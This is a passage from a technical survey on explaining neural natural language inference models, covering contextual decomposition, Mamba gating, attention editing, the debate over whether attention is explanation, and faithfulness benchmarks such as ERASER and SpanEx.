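Contextual decomposition puts −0.15 in $\beta$ and the rest in $\gamma$, so it can score "bad" as negative inside a positive phrase. Murdoch and colleagues found film reviews in which one part had the opposite sentiment to the whole, and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each method's scores separated positive from negative parts. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, compared with 0.61 for gradient times input, 0.58 for deleting words and 0.33 for integrated gradients.

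To measure negation, they subtracted the scores of the negating word and the negated phrase from the score of the two together. This calculation would suit inference because, unlike Shapley values, it can distinguish a conflict between the sentences from a redundancy within one of them. If "playing" and "nap" raise the score for contradiction by 4 only when both are present, the interaction is $4-0-0=4$. If either word is enough to raise the score by 4, and having both raises it no further, the interaction is $4-4-4=-4$.

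Murdoch and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers in which a single LSTM feeds the final layer directly. Applying their method to ESIM would require further rules for attention, comparison and pooling, where much of the interaction between "playing" and "nap" arises, rather than in the gates. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that the method only approximates a word's effect, and that its division of credit between a phrase and the phrase's interactions is another source of error. The method also does not split the output gate. It multiplies both parts by the same gate values, so any effect that "not" has through that gate gets no separate credit.

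### Gates in newer models

Gates are still in use in *state-space models* such as Mamba, which process text one token at a time as LSTMs do and compete with transformers on long inputs. In Mamba, the state $h_t$ and the current input $x_t$ combine as

$$
h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\, x_t
$$

The *selection gate* $\Delta_t$ does the work of both the input and forget gates in an LSTM. If $A$ is −1, a gate of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old state and adds little of the new token, while a gate of 3 keeps about 5% and adds a lot. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) points out that such gating multiplies successive terms, whereas attention adds weighted terms, and that the multiplication makes the model harder to analyse. The five-word products for the match-LSTM's forget gate have the same form.

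In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapted relevance propagation to Mamba and tested it on the natural language inference dataset SNLI, among others. They masked words from most to least relevant, then from least to most, and measured how much the class score differed between the two orders. For a Mamba model with 89.6% validation accuracy on SNLI, their method scored 0.99, integrated gradients 0.45, gradient times input −0.04 and random scores 0.01.

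Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tested how much relevance a gate should get. They treated the selection gate and the other input-dependent parameters of the state equation as constants, so that these received no relevance. Without this rule, the score on the film-review dataset SST-2 fell from 1.98 to 0.58. Mamba has a second gate, which multiplies the output of the state equation. The best rule for that gate gave it half the relevance and scored 1.98, compared with 1.58 when it got none. The second gate is not confined to values between 0 and 1, so it may carry content as well as control the flow. These results support the rule of Arras and colleagues for gates that control what the memory keeps, but not for every multiplication in a network. However, the method scores words, and the paper does not examine how the gates behave on entailed, neutral and contradictory pairs.

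Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, changed the gates, which the studies of inference models had not done. They gave two large Mamba-2 models a name followed by a long synthetic phone book, and asked for that person's number. Marking the right entry with the word "target" greatly improved accuracy. They then ran the models on the unmarked phone book, but with the gate values for the ten digits of the correct number taken from the marked version. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked version. Putting the unmarked gate values into the marked version removed the advantage. Simply scaling up the gates at those ten digits produced nearly perfect accuracy.

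Yarden and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect whether an entry was the right one from each layer's values. Without the marker, the classifiers could detect this clearly from the tokens' representations only after about ten layers, and from the gates several layers later. Some of the layers that mattered most for storing the number came before that point. Mamba computes its selection gate from the current token's representation alone, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on the previous hidden state. The match-LSTM can therefore respond to an earlier mismatch without other layers first adding that information to the current word's representation.

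The same replacement would be a good test of Wang and Jiang's hypothesis. One could take a premise with an entailed and a contradictory hypothesis of equal length, copy the forget gates from the entailed pair into the contradictory one, and see whether the label changes to entailment. If it did not, the difference in average gate values would be a by-product of the decision or the wording rather than how the model reaches its answer.

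Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) show in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* how easily such averages can mislead. In an earlier version of their work, features from inside a Mamba model identified rising, falling and sideways stock markets with a perfect F1 score of 1.00. They then removed the inputs that had helped to define those labels and stopped training the model to predict the labels. The score fell to 0.398, compared with 0.435 for a simple classifier on the raw inputs and 0.364 for features from an untrained Mamba. The selection gate still differed between market conditions by a statistically detectable amount, but the difference was too small to matter. Neither this study nor the phone-book experiments involve natural language inference, but the same two controls would suit a study of Wang and Jiang's forget gates, using an untrained match-LSTM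 and a classifier that predicts the label from the words of the hypothesis alone.

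## Does changing the attention change the prediction?

Copying gate values from one run of Mamba into another showed that the gates affected the answer, which a plot of their values could not have shown. The same reasoning applies to attention, because a high weight between two words may be a by-product of a decision the model reaches in some other way. If a researcher changes only that weight, reruns the later stages and gets a different label, the label must have depended on the weight.

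Editing the attention also tests attention saliency, because a derivative predicts the effect of a small edit. Larger edits show where that linear prediction becomes inaccurate. But an edit can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, and it may have no effect only because the same information also reached the classifier another way.

### Editing alignments by hand

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) built *NLIZE*, an interactive tool for such edits, and applied it to the decomposable attention model of Parikh and colleagues, trained on SNLI. A user clicks a cell in the attention grid and moves a slider. The tool rescales the row so that its weights still sum to 1, then reruns the rest of the model. It plots the prediction as a point in a triangle with one label at each corner, so the user can see the probabilities shift even when the predicted label stays the same.

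The tool can also replace single nouns and verbs with synonyms, which revealed one of the errors. The premise describes a very young child making a snowball "in a large pile of snow", and the hypothesis repeats it almost word for word. When "heap" replaced "pile" in the hypothesis, the model predicted neutral and did not align the two words well. Aligning them by hand moved the prediction to the boundary between neutral and entailment, so the poor alignment explains only part of the error. The model's comparison step also receives the vectors for "heap" and "pile", and Liu and colleagues suspected that those vectors were too different.

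In another example, the premise is "A woman in a green jacket is drinking tea" and the hypothesis is "A woman is drinking green tea". The model aligned the two occurrences of "green" and wrongly predicted entailment. Setting that alignment to zero changed the prediction to neutral, the correct label.

This is direct evidence that the alignment affected the label. It is weaker evidence for Liu and colleagues' diagnosis that the model ignored grammar and took both adjectives to describe the same thing. Breaking any good match leaves a word without support, which alone could push a model from entailment towards neutral. Breaking the alignment between the two occurrences of "woman" would have shown whether the effect was specific to "green".

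Attention saliency might have missed the alignment between the two occurrences of "green" because identical words tend to have high alignment scores, and saliency understates alignments with weights close to 1.

Liu and colleagues also found a correct prediction with a poor alignment. Given one sentence about a couple "taking a break from bicycling" and another about sisters who "sit next to their bikes", the model aligned "taking" with "next" but still predicted neutral.

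They then corrected an error by changing the model's parameters instead of its attention weights. Starting from the trained parameters $W$, the tool searches for new parameters $W'$ that minimise

$$
C\,J(W') + \lVert W' - W\rVert^2
$$

where $J$ is the loss for the label the user wants and $C$ sets how much that label matters compared with keeping the model as it was. The user can allow changes in the encoder, the attention stage, the classifier or any combination, which makes seven configurations. For one pair that the model had wrongly labelled as entailment, six configurations brought the prediction close to certainty for neutral. Only the configuration that updated the attention stage alone failed.

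The experts who used the tool concluded from one pair that attention combines word meanings, while the encoder and the classifier can create new ones. One pair is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. In the tea example, the model also labelled a neutral pair as entailment, but changing the attention weights alone corrected the error.

Liu and colleagues designed the tool's components as a Python library, described in *Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018). The library adds paraphrases made by translating a sentence into another language and back, and also works with a model that answers questions about a paragraph. They presented it at the same conference where Ghaeini and colleagues published their case study, so direct evidence of how an alignment affects a label was available from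 another technique that year.

There is little evidence that the tool helps people. Four visualisation researchers watched a demonstration and asked for clearer colours and legends. Five doctoral-level students of language processing then each used it for 30 minutes. One found a sentence pair for which the model's prediction stayed wrong even after he had forced the right alignment. All five called the tool convenient, but Liu and colleagues report that some thought it gave too little guidance to users who did not know the model well. The sessions had no comparison tool and no measure of whether the users' conclusions about the model were right.

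### Do other weights give the same answer?

Editing attention weights by hand shows what can happen in a few sentence pairs. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, instead ran automated tests over whole datasets, including SNLI. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

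Jain and Wallace's SNLI model is simpler than ESIM. A bidirectional LSTM encodes the premise, and a single vector representing the hypothesis determines the weight of each premise word. The classifier receives the weighted sum of the premise's hidden states. The model's attention map is a single row of weights. They left out models in which each sentence attends to the other, such as the decomposable model and ESIM.

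They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the average $\tau$ on SNLI between attention and gradients, and between attention and *leave-one-out*, the change in the output when one word is deleted.

| Predicted label | Gradient, LSTM encoder | Gradient, encoder without context | Leave-one-out, LSTM encoder |
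|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Contradiction | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Entailment | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

A $\tau$ of 0.40 means that attention and gradients rank about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was higher when each word's vector was independent of its neighbours. Jain and Wallace suggest that an LSTM spreads information between words, so the weight on "playing" applies to a vector that also contains information from the rest of the sentence.

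Two details make the SNLI result less damaging to attention than the paper's title implies. Gradients agreed with leave-one-out considerably better than attention did on every dataset except SNLI, so if deleting words is the standard, attention was not clearly worse than gradients on inference. The gradients also held the attention weights fixed, so they measured what a word contributes at its current weight. Attention saliency instead fixes the words' vectors and varies the alignment. A low correlation between attention and the paper's gradients does not show whether attention saliency is any good.

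For the test of alternative weights, Jain and Wallace shuffled each input's attention weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for *adversarial attention*, the weights that differ most from the original while leaving the prediction almost unchanged:

$$
\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\alpha'), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon
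$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of weights are and has a maximum of about 0.69. The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering.

They plot the SNLI results of both tests but give no averages. They report that every dataset had many cases in which very different weights gave effectively the same output, even though the original weight was high. In their SNLI example, the premise describes a man standing outside an ice cream shop and holding his bike, and the hypothesis is "a man is running on foot". Moving the attention to other premise words changed the output by only 0.002.

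Some of this freedom follows from arithmetic. Suppose a premise has three words, and putting all the attention on the first, second or third gives a class score of 2, 0 or 1 respectively. Splitting the attention equally between the first two words then gives a score of 1, and so does putting it all on the third. SNLI sentences average 14 words, and the attention weights sum to 1, so a typical set has 13 weights that can vary freely. The three class probabilities depend only on two differences between class scores, and in this model both are linear in the weights. That leaves 11 independent directions in which the weights can change without altering the prediction, at least until one of them reaches zero. Adversarial attention must therefore exist for almost any pair, but the search is needed to find how far the weights can move in each case before one reaches zero.

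### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the adversarial ones, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each input, independently of the parameters that normally compute them. There may be no single trained model that would produce all those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention may provide one of several explanations, so finding another does not make the first one false.

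In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter tested six binary classification tasks from "Attention is not Explanation": two on the sentiment of film reviews, two on news topics and two on medical diagnoses. None involved natural language inference, which they name as future work. They first compared models whose attention weights were all equal with models that learned the weights. Learning the weights raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.960 to 0.964 on AG News and from 0.706 to 0.775 on the diabetes task. They dropped both news datasets because attention that a model doesn't need cannot explain much about its predictions. They also retrained the model with eight random seeds and found that changing the seed alone changed the attention weights considerably on some inputs.

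They then trained a complete adversary to imitate the original model's predictions on all inputs while its attention diverged as far as possible from the original's. On the IMDb film reviews, one adversary reached a divergence of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69 and had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. Jain and Wallace's central finding therefore held under this stricter test on IMDb, although in general the adversaries imitated the original's predictions less accurately than the separate searches did.

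Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without context, and trained it to classify the text using those fixed weights. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
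| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the original weights were far more useful to the simple network than the adversary's, so they evidently mark words that are informative about the label. But this result concerns the simple network, and the LSTM may have relied on other words. The test therefore does not establish faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a model depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they advise caution to anyone who seeks a single true explanation of a model in its attention.

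### Single texts and sentence pairs

Most of this evidence came from tasks with one input text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argue in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* that inference is different. In a single-text classifier, a word's attention score depends on its own hidden state and a vector that is the same for every input. They point out that the attention weight therefore works like a gate on each word. In inference, the score for a premise word also depends on the hypothesis, so the weights carry information about how the two sentences relate.

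They compared three conditions: the learned weights, equal weights during both training and testing, and learned weights shuffled at test time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Task | Learned weights | Equal weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | inference | 75.7 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI | inference | 61.1 | 34.5 | 33.5 |
| SST | sentiment | 83.4 | 82.4 | 81.7 |
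| IMDb | sentiment | 90.7 | 89.9 | 85.6 |
| AG News | topic | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.5 |
| Yelp | rating | 66.7 | 66.2 | 58.9 |

The design of the inference model explains most of this large contrast. Vashishth and colleagues describe a classifier that receives only the weighted sum of the premise's hidden states, so the hypothesis can affect the label only by changing the weights. With equal weights, the classifier has no access to the hypothesis. Since the SNLI workers wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels for every premise, the premise alone doesn't help predict the label, and accuracy has to fall to about a third.

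ESIM does not have this bottleneck, because its classifier also receives the hypothesis words directly. It lost little accuracy when Chen and colleagues removed attention in one direction and retrained it. Rocktäschel and colleagues' model also did well using only its bypass. When Vashishth and colleagues set the attention weights equal in a variant of that model, accuracy fell to 33.9%, which suggests that their variant had no bypass. Their results show that attention is necessary where it is the only route from the hypothesis to the classifier, but not how much it matters in models with other routes.

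Even weights that a model depends on can be hard to interpret. If information about the hypothesis can reach the prediction only through the weights on premise words, training may make those weights encode the hypothesis rather than show which premise words matter. For instance, a model could put more weight on the premise's full stop whenever the hypothesis contains a negation. Shuffling the weights would ruin its accuracy, but a reader who took them as a guide to the important premise words would be misled. Vashishth and colleagues asked annotators whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to the prediction, and the annotators agreed that they were for 98.5% of examples in a question-answering task, but this check was not run on inference.

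The shuffling results are compatible with the adversarial ones, even though the two studies used much the same kind of model. For a typical premise, many sets of attention weights preserve the prediction, and an optimiser can search for one. A random shuffle is unlikely to produce one, because it would have to keep two differences between class scores nearly unchanged.

The distinction between single texts and pairs also does not hold for transformers. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in these models, performance dropped substantially on single texts as well. In a transformer, each word attends to the others in its own text, so the weights do not act as simple gates.

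### Removing weights until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked a less demanding question, whether attention correctly ranks the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran the classifier. All four tasks were text classification: predicting the topics of Yahoo Answers questions and the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

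Serrano and Smith found that removing the single highest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. In their main model, however, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of the documents, even though the attention layer typically covered ten sentences or fewer. They therefore removed weights one after another until the decision flipped, and compared several orders of removal, since the decision should flip early if the weights are ranked well.

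One order ranked the attention weights by size, another by the derivative of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, from the most positive down, and a third by the product of each weight and its derivative. In every model that mixes context into each vector before attention, the number of documents that flipped sooner with the derivative order was at least 1.6 times the number that flipped sooner with the weight order. In most models, the derivative order also removed less of the total attention before the flip, often by about 0.25 out of 1. The product order usually did slightly better still.

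For single removals the result was different. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the item with the highest derivative flipped fewer decisions than removing the item with the highest weight. The formula for removal explains why. Let $a_j$ be the derivative of a linear class score with respect to the weight $\alpha_j$, and $\bar a$ the average of these derivatives, weighted by attention. Removing item $j$ and rescaling the rest lowers the score by

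$$
\frac{\alpha_j\,(a_j - \bar a)}{1-\alpha_j}
$$

Suppose one item has a weight of 0.6 and a derivative of 2, another has a weight of 0.01 and a derivative of 3, and the remaining items have derivatives of 0. The attention-weighted average of the derivatives is 1.23. Removing the first item lowers the score by about 1.16, while removing the second lowers it by about 0.02. The derivative order still starts with the second item, because it does not account for the weights. This matters less over a longer sequence, since removing an item with a tiny weight does little harm. The derivative order also has the advantage of leaving evidence against the predicted class until last. The weight order removes such evidence early whenever its weight is high, which strengthens the prediction that the removals are meant to overturn. Ordering by the product of weight and derivative uses both, and removing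 its top item flipped more decisions than removing the item with the highest attention weight in all 24 models.

Whether the model encoded context before applying attention mattered here too. With an LSTM-like encoder over the whole document, the decision often did not change until most of the items had been removed. It changed much sooner with an encoder that mixed only neighbouring words, and even sooner without an encoder. In models without an encoder, the attention weights did as well as the derivatives or better. This fits the higher correlations that Jain and Wallace found without context. It also suggests that an attention map of the basic decomposable model, which compares words without their context, is more trustworthy than a map of ESIM.

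### What this means for maps and for saliency

Given these experiments, a high attention weight should not be treated as the reason for a label, because other weights could often have produced the same label and correcting an alignment does not always correct a mistake. The experiments do not show that attention is irrelevant to inference. On SNLI, attention agreed with word deletion about as well as gradients did, and Jiang and colleagues nearly preserved ESIM's class scores using only the few alignments with the largest weights. An ESIM attention map can therefore identify alignments that the model depends on as a group, but it does not show which label each one favours.

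Part of the criticism does not apply to attention saliency. A derivative describes how the score responds around the weights that the model actually computed, so the existence of other weights with the same output is no objection to it. But none of the four studies from 2019 tested attention saliency, and the success of gradients in Serrano and Smith's experiments is not direct evidence for it, because the two methods differ. Serrano and Smith differentiated with respect to the weights after the softmax and kept the sign, while Ghaeini and colleagues differentiated with respect to the attention scores before the softmax and took the absolute value.

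Attention saliency has an advantage because it uses the derivative taken before the softmax. This derivative is the numerator of the removal formula, so it already includes the attention weight. It therefore resembles the successful product of weight and gradient more than the plain gradient, and ranking by it would not put the item of weight 0.01 first.

The missing sign is a weakness of attention saliency. In the earlier example with "playing", the word "taking" had a derivative of −1, and removing its alignment raised the score. Serrano and Smith's orders would remove "taking" last. Attention saliency ranks it second, almost level with "nap", so removing alignments in order of saliency would soon remove evidence against the prediction. Keeping the sign and dividing by $1-\alpha_j$ to undo the saturation would avoid both problems in a linear model, but only approximately in ESIM.

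These results appear to conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues, who found that gradients ranked ESIM's alignments much worse than attention weights did. Their test measured how well a ranking preserves the scores, which favours attention weights, while Serrano and Smith's measured how well it overturns the decision. Overturning a decision requires separating evidence for it from evidence against it, which attention weights cannot do. The models and tasks also differed, so running both tests on ESIM would show how much the choice of test matters.

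### Later interventions

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) still describes the direct use of attention weights as a matter of debate. It also describes Grad-SAM, a method for transformers that multiplies each weight by its derivative, much as Serrano and Smith did, but first sets negative derivatives to zero. This avoids mistaking evidence against a prediction for evidence in its favour, but it also hides the evidence against it.

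Other researchers have moved from displaying attention to replacing it, a shift that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces to the doubts raised in 2019. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaced attention heads, the separate attention mechanisms inside a transformer layer, with short symbolic programs. The model did better on later tasks with the programs than with the same heads removed, so the programs captured at least some of what the heads contributed.

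Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the attention scores before the softmax, the same kind of scores that attention saliency takes gradients with respect to. In four language models, they added a constant of up to 2 to the score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, and tested whether the models then made better use of earlier text. The largest constant raised attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. A larger LLaMA model got worse, though in only two runs.

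Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through the information in their hidden states, and that how much attention they receive matters little. The "heap" and "pile" edit is consistent with this, since a better alignment could not make up for word vectors that the model treated as different. But the intervention was weaker than it sounds. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight relative to unchanged tokens by about 7.4, but if these tokens had already held half of the attention, their weights should have risen by only about 76%. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 or more. The experiments did not include natural language inference, and nobody has yet run the corresponding test on ESIM. That test would raise each alignment score by a fixed amount and compare the change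 in the class score with the change that attention saliency predicts.

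## Which explanations do best when they are scored side by side?

Editing attention weights can show whether a prediction depends on them, but it does not rank attention against gradients, erasure or Shapley values. Ranking them requires a test that applies to every method. Researchers usually take the words each explanation ranks highest, then rerun the model without those words or with only those words.

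### Deleting the words, or keeping only them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave this test its standard form. Let $s(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label for a sentence pair $x$, and let the *rationale* $R$ be the set of words that an explanation selects. Deleting those words gives the pair $x_{-R}$, and deleting all the others gives $x_R$. The two measures are

$$
\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{-R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R)
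$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the probability drops sharply when the selected words are removed. It also has a low sufficiency score, because the probability stays almost the same when only those words are kept.

Suppose a model gives the nap pair a probability of 0.95 for contradiction. The table compares three possible rationales, using invented probabilities.

| Words selected | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
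|---|---|---|---|---|
| "playing", "nap" | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| "taking a nap" | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| "kid", "garden" | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

"Kid" and "garden" do badly on both measures, but which of the other two rationales is better depends on the measure. Deleting "taking a nap" leaves "A kid is in the garden", which follows from the premise, so a good model should give contradiction a very low probability. But "taking a nap" contradicts nothing on its own, because no premise remains. "Playing" and "nap" still conflict when kept alone, but deleting them leaves the odd fragment "taking a", and this model still gives contradiction a fairly high probability.

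The rationales also differ in length, and deleting more words usually does more damage. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the input's words. These percentages suit long documents better than short inference pairs. The nap pair has sixteen words, so the top 1% and 5% each come to less than one word.

### Agreement with human highlights

*ERASER* is also a benchmark. People marked rationales in every dataset it includes, one of which is for natural language inference, so researchers can score a method on how well it matches those rationales. For SNLI, the rationales are the highlights in *e-SNLI* by Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), who also collected a written explanation of each label. The highlights cover the whole corpus, including 549,367 training pairs and 9,824 test pairs.

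Under the instructions, annotators could highlight only hypothesis words in a neutral pair, but had to highlight at least one word in each sentence of a contradiction. A method that marks premise words in a neutral pair therefore loses points even if the model relied on those words.

Agreement with these highlights measures an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model. A faithful explanation of the imagined model that answers "contradiction" at any mention of sleep would score badly.

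Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, scored single-word methods on agreement and faithfulness, among other properties. They trained a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and the transformer BERT on each of three datasets, e-SNLI and two sentiment datasets. On e-SNLI, the models' F1 scores were about 0.77, 0.79 and 0.89, respectively. Atanasova (2022) reports in *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* that gradient-based methods came first or second on these two properties for all three models and all three tasks.

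More accurate models did not consistently have explanations that agreed better with people. On e-SNLI, explanations of the CNN matched the human highlights better than explanations of the LSTM, although the LSTM was slightly more accurate. Scores across the properties were highest for the CNN and lowest for the transformer, which was the most accurate model and is the type that researchers now use most.

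Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, used another test and got a different ranking. They treated an explanation as a message in which an explainer passes a few words of the input to a recipient, who tries to guess the classifier's decision. In experiments that included SNLI, attention-based explanations conveyed the decision better than gradients or erasure did. The two studies do not contradict each other, since the words that help a recipient guess the label may not be the words the classifier used.

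### Which phrases do people connect?

Highlights show which words people consider important, but not which premise word they connect with which hypothesis word. They are therefore a poor standard for a method such as attention saliency, which scores word pairs. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) introduced SpanEx, a dataset in which people annotated such connections between phrases. It covers 3,865 pairs from SNLI and 3,206 from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which the evidence serves as the premise and a claim as the hypothesis.

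Three annotators saw each pair with its correct label. They linked phrases in the premise to phrases in the hypothesis and marked each link as a synonym, an antonym, or a case of one phrase being more general than the other. They linked the longest phrases that fitted first, then shorter ones inside them where possible. The researchers automatically recorded any phrase without a partner as a "dangler".

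The rules draw on natural logic, which some of the older systems used to try to prove the hypothesis. A contradiction needs at least one antonym link. In an entailed pair, every part of the hypothesis must match or generalise something in the premise. A neutral pair needs a hypothesis phrase that is more specific than its counterpart in the premise or has no counterpart there.

By these rules, "playing" and "taking a nap" would be antonyms, while "with her family" would be a dangler. Ghaeini and colleagues' saliency map linked "her family" with "kid" because a grid of word pairs cannot mark a phrase as unpaired. Interaction explanations therefore suit contradictions better than they suit many neutral pairs.

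People often choose different links. In the SNLI part of SpanEx, all three annotators marked exactly the same link in only 11% of cases for short phrases and 24% for long ones. Counting links as the same when they share at least one word on each side raises these figures to 20% and 65%. When all three chose exactly the same phrases, they usually agreed on the relation too, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Knowing the label made this easier, since the rules allowed antonyms only in contradictions. Ray Choudhury and colleagues regard the differing links as complementary reasons for the same label, so an explanation that matches one annotator but not another is not necessarily wrong.

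They then tested whether the links affected the predictions of six fine-tuned BERT-family models. They deleted linked phrases and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell, adjusting for the number of words deleted. They compared this with deleting random phrases from both sentences, or one phrase from a human link and a random phrase from the other sentence. Among short phrases, deleting those linked by the relations that should decide the label always had more effect than deleting fully random phrases. It also had more effect than deleting half-random pairs, except on SNLI entailment examples.

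That exception probably comes from the test itself. Deleting matching phrases from both sentences leaves text that still matches. Deleting "playing" from the garden premise and "having fun" from the entailed hypothesis leaves two statements that a kid is in the garden, so a good model should still predict entailment. Deleting "playing" and a random hypothesis word leaves "having fun" unsupported. Comprehensiveness therefore penalises an explanation for correctly pairing the words that make one sentence follow from the other.

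Links that more annotators agreed on also had a larger effect on the models. This is encouraging, but it doesn't necessarily mean the models reason as people do, because the most obvious antonyms are easy for three annotators to notice and probably easy for a model to learn too.

### Words, word pairs and phrase pairs

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also proposed a way to extract phrase pairs from a model. They treated the attention weights between the two sentences as links in a network and grouped densely linked words with the Louvain algorithm, which finds communities in large networks. The resulting phrases often preserved the prediction, but deleting them lowered its probability less than deleting the random or half-random phrases.

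Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared such phrase pairs with word pairs and single words. They derived all three types from Shapley values, from attention and from integrated gradients, which gives nine methods:

- **Single words** have a Shapley value, an attention weight or an integrated gradient each.
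- **Word pairs** have one score for a premise word and a hypothesis word together. The gradient version applies integrated gradients to the attention between the two words and combines the results from all layers.
- **Phrase pairs** come from clustering the word-pair scores with the Louvain algorithm.

Sun and colleagues explained BERT and BART, a transformer with separate encoder and decoder, on SNLI and FEVER. They used three techniques, which gave 12 cases for comparing the three types of explanation. Phrase pairs contain more words than single-word explanations, so the researchers counted the words in the top phrase pairs for each input and allowed the same number for the other types. They replaced deleted words with a mask token and recorded how often the predicted label changed, instead of how far its probability fell.

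Single words were the most comprehensive type in 7 of the 12 cases and word pairs in the other 5. Phrase pairs were the most sufficient type in 7 cases and single words in 3. Sun and colleagues attribute the poor comprehensiveness of phrase pairs to extra words that make a phrase coherent but do not affect the label. The sufficiency count is less certain than the comprehensiveness count because higher values are better under their formula, but lower values are better according to their plot captions.

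Single words and phrase pairs always scored higher than random selection on comprehensiveness, but the gradient-based word pairs mostly did not. In those cases, replacing the words in the pairs ranked most important changed the label less often than replacing words at random.

Sun and colleagues also measured agreement with the SpanEx links and *simulatability*, which is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's output. They used a second model, the *agent*, in place of a person. The agent has the same architecture as the original model and learns to predict that model's labels, right or wrong. One agent $A_E$ receives the sentences with the explanation marked in them, and another agent $A_0$ receives only the sentences. With $\hat y$ for the original model's predictions, simulatability is the difference between their F1 scores:

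$$
\text{simulatability} = \text{F1}\big(A_E(x_E), \hat y\big) - \text{F1}\big(A_0(x), \hat y\big)
$$

On SNLI, the agents without explanations scored 84.7 for BERT and 79.9 for BART. The table gives each method's agreement with human links as average precision, followed by its simulatability in F1 points. Average precision would be 100 if every linked pair ranked above every unlinked pair.

| Explanation | Agreement, BERT | Agreement, BART | Simulatability, BERT | Simulatability, BART |
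|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, Shapley | – | – | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| Single words, attention | – | – | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Single words, gradients | – | – | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Word pairs, Shapley | 29.0 | 32.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Word pairs, attention | 37.0 | 35.2 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Word pairs, gradients | 35.1 | 33.1 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Word pairs, random | 23.4 | 13.8 | – | – |
| Phrase pairs, Shapley | 30.2 | 37.4 | 3.2 | 7.9 |
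| Phrase pairs, attention | 57.4 | 47.3 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Phrase pairs, gradients | 39.4 | 34.2 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Phrase pairs, random | 33.8 | 28.3 | – | – |

Phrase pairs derived from attention agreed best with the human annotators on both models. Sun and colleagues also scored agreement on single words, ignoring how the annotators had connected them, but these scores barely separate the best method from random selection. For BERT, random selections scored between 75 and 77, the best method scored 79.6, and integrated gradients for single words scored 70.7. The annotators' links evidently cover most words in a typical SNLI pair, so almost any selection overlaps with them.

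Sun and colleagues report that phrase pairs had the highest simulatability in 9 of the 12 cases, although their tables show 10. They also report that phrase pairs improved the agent by up to 7.9 points. That figure comes from Shapley values for BART on SNLI, where single words improved it slightly more, by 8.3 points.

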